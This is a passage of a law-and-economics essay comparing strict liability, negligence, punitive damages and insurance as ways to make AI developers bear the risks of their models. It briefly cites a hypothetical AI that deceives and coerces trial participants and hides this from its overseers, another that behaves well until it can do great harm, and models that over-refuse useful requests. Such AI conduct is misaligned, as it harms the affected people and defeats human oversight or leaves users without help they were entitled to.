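Either version would raise the price of using AI if juries sometimes ruled against careful developers. In the earlier example, an agent costs $2 a task to run and causes 50 cents of expected harm to strangers. If all the harm comes from malfunctions and careful developers lose 60% of the lawsuits, expected damages are 30 cents a task and the price rises to $2.30. A customer who values the task at $2.20 no longer buys it, but one who values it at $2.40 still does, even though it costs society $2.50. If juries could always recognize due care, careful developers would win every case and the price would fall back to $2. The doctrine makes negligence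 easier to prove, but it reduces overuse only to the extent that juries wrongly find careful developers negligent.

A malfunction is also weakest as evidence of a skipped precaution when no available test could have revealed the danger, as in the failures that worry Weil most. The plaintiff then has to argue that the developer knew enough about the risk that it should not have released the model, a claim that courts have yet to settle.

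Victims of an AI-run scam would also struggle to recover, because negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to avoid releasing AI agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had failed to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider.

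### What judging releases would leave out

Even if courts accept claims of negligent release, a jury would consider whether a model's benefits justified its risks overall, not whether people used it too much. In the five-unit example, the careful injurer's activity is worth 30 in total and costs society 25, so a jury would find it worth doing, even though the last two units cost more than they are worth. Courts could keep out models that do more harm than good, but people would still use the remaining models too much.

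Even if a court knew that a tenth of an agent's tasks were not worth their risk, a victim could rarely show that one of those tasks had caused the injury. Proving causation is much easier when the release was the negligent act, because the model could not have hurt anyone if the developer had kept it back. (The developer might still reply that a scammer would have used a rival's model.)

Courts could partly control the pace of releases. They can judge a rushed launch if the developer abandoned tests it had planned, as the Raine family alleges. It would be harder for them to find that a developer should have waited for tools that did not yet exist. In the earlier example, a jury would have to estimate how much safer the future tools would have made the model before it could find the developer negligent for not waiting six months. Under strict liability, the developer makes that estimate itself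 and pays for the harm if it is wrong.

Judges may also refuse to let juries consider whether a release was negligent. The *Restatement (Third)* says that when a plaintiff claims it was negligent merely to manufacture a product, a court may weigh competing social concerns and decide that the manufacturer owed no duty. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes do this, and suggests that they may need to dismiss many claims about models with widely useful but dangerous capabilities, so that fear of lawsuits does not keep those models off the market. But whenever courts rule out such claims, release again becomes part of the activity level in Dari Mattiacci's sense, and negligence law gives developers no reason to limit releases.

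Another gap would remain even if courts judged every company's activity correctly. Polinsky (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting*, modeled an industry of identical firms that outsiders can freely join. Each firm produces output q at cost C(q), spends z on care, and causes D(z) of harm to others. New firms enter until the price only just covers their average cost. If every firm takes the efficient amount of care, z*, the price settles at:

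- under strict liability, [C(q) + z* + D(z*)] / q
- under negligence, [C(q) + z*] / q

Under negligence, the price leaves out the harm that remains despite due care, so it is too low and too many firms enter. Suppose running an AI company with due care costs $100 million a year and causes another $20 million of expected harm. A newcomer that expects $110 million in revenue will enter, although it costs society $120 million. A court could find that each company took the right care and produced the right amount, but it could not hold any of them responsible for the number of companies.

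A stricter standard of care could make up for this. If courts required each company to spend another $20 million on precautions, its costs would reach $120 million, and Polinsky shows that the price and the number of firms would match those under strict liability. Some of the money would go on precautions that cost more than they were worth. These results assume perfect competition, as Tsuneki (2009) notes in *Socially Optimal Liability Rules for Firms with Natural Monopoly*, so they apply better to companies that build products on existing models than to the handful of frontier developers.

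Negligence can also produce too little activity. Gilo, in *Negligence and insufficient activity*, gives the example of a factory that could eliminate its pollution by spending $120 on a taller smokestack. At low output, it earns $1,000 and causes $110 of harm. At high output, it earns $1,100 and would cause $130 of harm without the smokestack.

| Choice | Factory's gain under negligence | Factory's gain under strict liability | Gain to society |
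|---|---|---|---|
| Low output, no new smokestack | $1,000 | $890 | $890 |
| High output, new smokestack | $980 | $980 | $980 |

At low output, the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so a court would not require it and the factory would pay nothing. The court would require it at high output, so under negligence the factory stays small and keeps polluting, although society would be better off if it expanded and built the smokestack, as it would under strict liability.

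Negligence law can give a developer a reason to limit a model's release when the cost of a precaution does not rise with output, as is true of much AI safety testing. A small developer might restrict access to its model to stay below the scale at which a court would expect an expensive testing program. The largest developers are less likely to do this, because they would give up far more revenue than the testing would cost.

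## When strict liability gets the amount of AI activity wrong

In Shavell's model, strict liability leads to the right amount of activity because the injurer keeps all of the benefit and can pay for all of the harm. Neither may be true of an AI developer. If people who pay nothing benefit from its models, strict liability will make the developer release too little. If the developer can't pay for the harm its models might do, it will release too much and may also spend too little on safety.

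### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, even though other people enjoy some of the benefits it creates without paying for them. He cites Keith Hylton's 2008 article *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* for this objection. He thinks it is especially strong for AI, because general-purpose technologies like the computer and the internet tend to benefit many outsiders.

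In the five-unit example, the injurer does three units under strict liability and five under negligence. Suppose each unit also gives outsiders a benefit of e. The injurer ignores this benefit under both rules, so it does as many units as before, and welfare becomes:

- under strict liability, 9 + 3e
- under negligence, 5 + 5e

When e = 2, welfare is 15 under both rules. Strict liability is better if outsiders gain less than 2, and negligence is better if they gain more. At e = 2, the best outcome is four units. The fourth unit is worth 6 in total, 4 to the injurer and 2 to outsiders, which is more than its cost of 5, while the fifth is worth only 4 in total. Strict liability leads to three units and negligence to five.

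The two rules tie when the outside benefit, e, is half of the residual harm, which was 4 per unit. This holds whenever demand falls in a straight line, because strict liability overcharges the injurer by e and negligence undercharges it by 4 − e. In an example from Shavell, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the firm should pay $4,000. Strict liability charges it $1,000 too much, and negligence $4,000 too little. This argument therefore favors negligence for AI only if AI's outside benefits are large compared with the harm that remains after due care, and Ramakrishnan's examples don't show that they are.

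Most of AI's benefits go to its users, who usually pay for them. But a developer deciding whether to release a model at all may also undercount what its users gain. Shavell makes a similar point about a railroad that considers serving a new town. It can't charge each passenger exactly what the trip is worth, so the town may gain more than the railroad earns. Suppose that, after running costs, a model would be worth $3 billion to its users, earn its developer at most $1 billion, and cause $1.5 billion of expected harm to strangers. A strictly liable developer would not release it, although releasing it would leave society $1.5 billion better off.

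The judge in an English case, *Powell v Fall* (1880), said that if the profit from a dangerous machine won't cover the damage it does, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That is correct only if the owner's profit reflects all the good the machine does.

### Subsidies and refusals

Shavell would keep strict liability and add a subsidy equal to the outside benefit. The blasting firm would pay $5,000 in damages per job and receive $1,000. In the five-unit example with e = 2, a subsidy of 2 per unit cuts the injurer's cost from 5 to 3. The injurer then does four units, and welfare is 16, compared with 15 under either rule alone.

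Weil gives the same reply for AI. He wants governments to direct grants, tax credits and prizes to the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one. It is worth more to developers whose models do more harm, regardless of how much those models benefit outsiders.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also argues that a general subsidy would not stop models from refusing useful requests. Suppose a user asks for code that could also be used in an attack. The answer is worth $20 to the typical user and earns the developer one cent, but the small chance of misuse makes the expected harm $5. A strictly liable developer will train its model to refuse. A yearly grant won't change this, because the developer gets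 the grant whether or not the model answers. Only a payment for answering that kind of request would help, and the government would have to know which kinds to subsidize.

Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if a jury finds that letting the model answer was reasonable. Ramakrishnan admits that legal costs and mistaken verdicts would still make developers somewhat too cautious, though less so if judges dismissed weak claims early.

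Developers lose customers when their models refuse too often, so they have a reason to find alternatives, such as charging more for risky answers or checking who is asking. If an answer is worth $20 to a security firm, the firm should be willing to pay an extra $5 to cover the expected harm. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting users verify their identity to get access to its models for high-risk cybersecurity work. These alternatives work less well for someone who asks a free chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take, because that person is unlikely to pay extra or prove who they are. A refusal could leave them worse off.

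Another solution is to limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be hard to decide which capabilities qualify. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and if attackers already have similar tools, releasing it may help defenders more. Rhode Island's bill instead limits strict liability to conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. This would avoid many of these refusals, because a person who carefully answers a question about safe doses doesn't commit a tort.

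### Developers that cannot pay

A court can't collect more than a company has. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court would award, and both Weil and Ramakrishnan think that a large enough AI catastrophe would bankrupt any developer. Harm beyond what the developer can pay for costs it nothing. Suppose, as Ramakrishnan does, that a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

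Another of his examples compares the two rules more closely. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety programs.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Expected damages paid under strict liability | Developer's total cost | Society's total cost |
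|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer bears only 2.5% of the expected harm, because it can pay $5 billion of the $200 billion. It therefore buys the basic program, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. It will also release the model if it expects to earn more than $60 million, even though the release costs society about $2 billion. Strict liability is supposed to control the amount of activity, but it has little effect on it in this case.

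Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programs, because spending more on safety improves its chance of escaping liability. His figures support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one. If a court requires the advanced program, the developer can comply for $50 million and owe nothing, whereas buying the basic program and risking bankruptcy would cost it $60 million. Expected harm is then $1 billion, half of what it is under strict liability.

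But a court that weighed costs and benefits correctly would require the comprehensive program, because the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. Compliance would then cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to ignore the standard and buy the basic program, as it would under strict liability. The court would therefore get more safety by setting the standard below the correct level.

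Ramakrishnan does not work through these calculations, which leave out reputational harm and punitive damages. Either could make the developer more careful, as could greater wealth. A developer with more than $30 billion would buy the comprehensive program if negligence law required it, and one with more than $37.5 billion would buy it under strict liability. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability for some developers that are too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but not for all.

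A negligence rule also leaves the amount of activity uncontrolled. A developer that bought the required advanced program would release its model for any revenue above $50 million, although the release would cost society $1.05 billion. The Future of Life Institute's model bill chooses strict liability but does not avoid the problem, because it covers only catastrophes, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

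### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe while they still can. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

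An award of $2 billion makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to occur and lead to a lawsuit. If the chance was 10%, the developer's expected liability was $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the other 90% of cases, in which nobody sues.

Weil's formula can make this correction. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he sets a plaintiff's punitive damages, S, at:

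S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

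Suppose the clinical trial had a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and EP equals EA. CT is then $1 million, and the formula gives the correct total of $20 billion. But Weil later treats CT as the harm the system actually did, which makes it $10 million and brings the award back to $2 billion.

This choice also affects what developers try to prevent. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that companies might eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. If punitive damages are scaled up to account for the chance that no suit occurs, a company that halves its near misses faces awards twice as large, so it saves nothing. Without this scaling, it halves its expected punitive damages even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

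Scaled awards can be too large to collect. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, half of the $20 billion award. He explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten near misses per catastrophe, they can cover only ten times that loss. At a limit of $10 billion, covering a $1 trillion catastrophe would require at least 100 near misses per catastrophe. To reach that ratio in the clinical-trial example, a near miss would need at least a 20% chance of happening.

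Weil concedes that near misses may be too rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He argues that lawsuits don't have to be common, because developers will take precautions if they merely expect to be sued. But if a system behaves well until it can do enormous harm, its developer may have little reason to expect a lawsuit over a smaller harm first.

American law is another obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to make them many times larger than ordinary compensation. Even the unscaled award is 200 times the participants' losses. Weil told AXRP that courts had not followed an earlier proposal by Polinsky and Shavell to base punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability. He thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change.

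### Compulsory insurance

Under Weil's insurance requirement, developers would need more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk Weil gave in February lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

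Suppose the developer with $5 billion in assets must also carry $10 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the damages it expects to pay. The developer now bears the expected cost of up to $15 billion of harm. The basic program costs it $160 million in total, the advanced one $125 million and the comprehensive one $215 million, so it chooses the advanced program. It would choose the comprehensive one only if the law required more than $32.5 billion of insurance, over three times what Weil says insurers tend to offer.

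The insurer must also be able to tell how safe the model is. If it charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the developer would have no more reason to buy a better program than before. Weil suggests that insurers could rely on safety evaluations.

Insurance can help strict liability limit activity, because the developer pays the premium even if no accident occurs. In this example the developer would still pay for only 7.5% of the expected harm. Under negligence, an insurer would expect to pay nothing for a developer that took due care, so the premium would not discourage it from releasing too many models.

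Weil concedes that two other limits would remain. Developers may move to countries with weaker liability rules. They could still owe damages for hurting people elsewhere, but victims might struggle to collect from a developer with few assets in the victims' country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

A release can also make rivals less careful. Weil thinks Meta plausibly helped other developers catch up when it published its open-weight model Llama 3.1, which could push the leading companies to rush out new products. If one of those products hurts someone, the victim can sue the company that made it but not Meta. Strict liability therefore doesn't make a developer account for all the harm a release might cause, and Weil says open releases may need direct regulation.

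### Harm that victims cannot trace

Even a solvent developer pays only when a victim can show which model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder with open-weight models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what customers do with it, but if attackers download a model and run it themselves, victims may never find out which one they used.

Suppose a developer expects $100 million of harm if it keeps a model on its own servers and $300 million if it publishes the weights. Victims can trace 80% of the harm to the developer in the first case and 10% in the second. Under strict liability, the developer then expects to pay $80 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $30 million if it publishes the weights, so it will publish them if the two options are otherwise equally profitable.

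Under negligence, a court might find that publishing the weights was careless. The developer would then expect to pay $30 million for publishing them and owe nothing for the safer release, so it would keep the model on its servers. But if the court considered both releases reasonable, negligence would give the developer no reason to prefer either.

Strict liability can also lead to too few open releases. A developer that gives its model away earns little from it directly, while outsiders may gain a great deal, for example because independent researchers can study its safety. Liability for even a tenth of the harm could stop such a release.

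Switching to strict liability might also make causation harder to prove. According to Ramakrishnan, when American courts relax the burden of proving causation, they often do so because there is strong evidence that the defendant was negligent. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. If victims no longer had to prove negligence, judges might demand better evidence of causation, though Ramakrishnan calls this speculative. Victims could still offer evidence of carelessness to avoid that problem, but they would then lose much of the convenience of strict liability.

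### Evidence from vaccines and driving

There is little direct evidence on how much these incentives change behavior. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits had revitalized the vaccine market. Research flourished, regulators approved several new vaccines, and prices partly stabilized. This fits the argument about outside benefits, since vaccinated people also help protect others. But Engstrom's statement does not show how much of the recovery came from the change in liability. It also compares liability with protection from liability, so it is weak evidence about the choice between strict liability and negligence.

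French and German drivers, unlike American ones, are usually strictly liable for injuring pedestrians and cyclists. Shavell predicts that strict liability in the United States would raise the cost of insurance per mile driven, so people would drive less, delivery companies would combine more loads, and some parents would make their children wait longer to drive. Vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015, so even a small effect could save many lives. A simple comparison with France or Germany would not confirm these predictions, because fuel prices, public transport and the layout of cities also affect how much people drive.

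Neither Weil nor Ramakrishnan provides measurements of how liability affects the number of AI models companies release or how much people use them. Even if one state adopts strict liability, researchers may struggle to measure its effect on releases, because a developer that launches a model nationwide makes a single decision covering every state.
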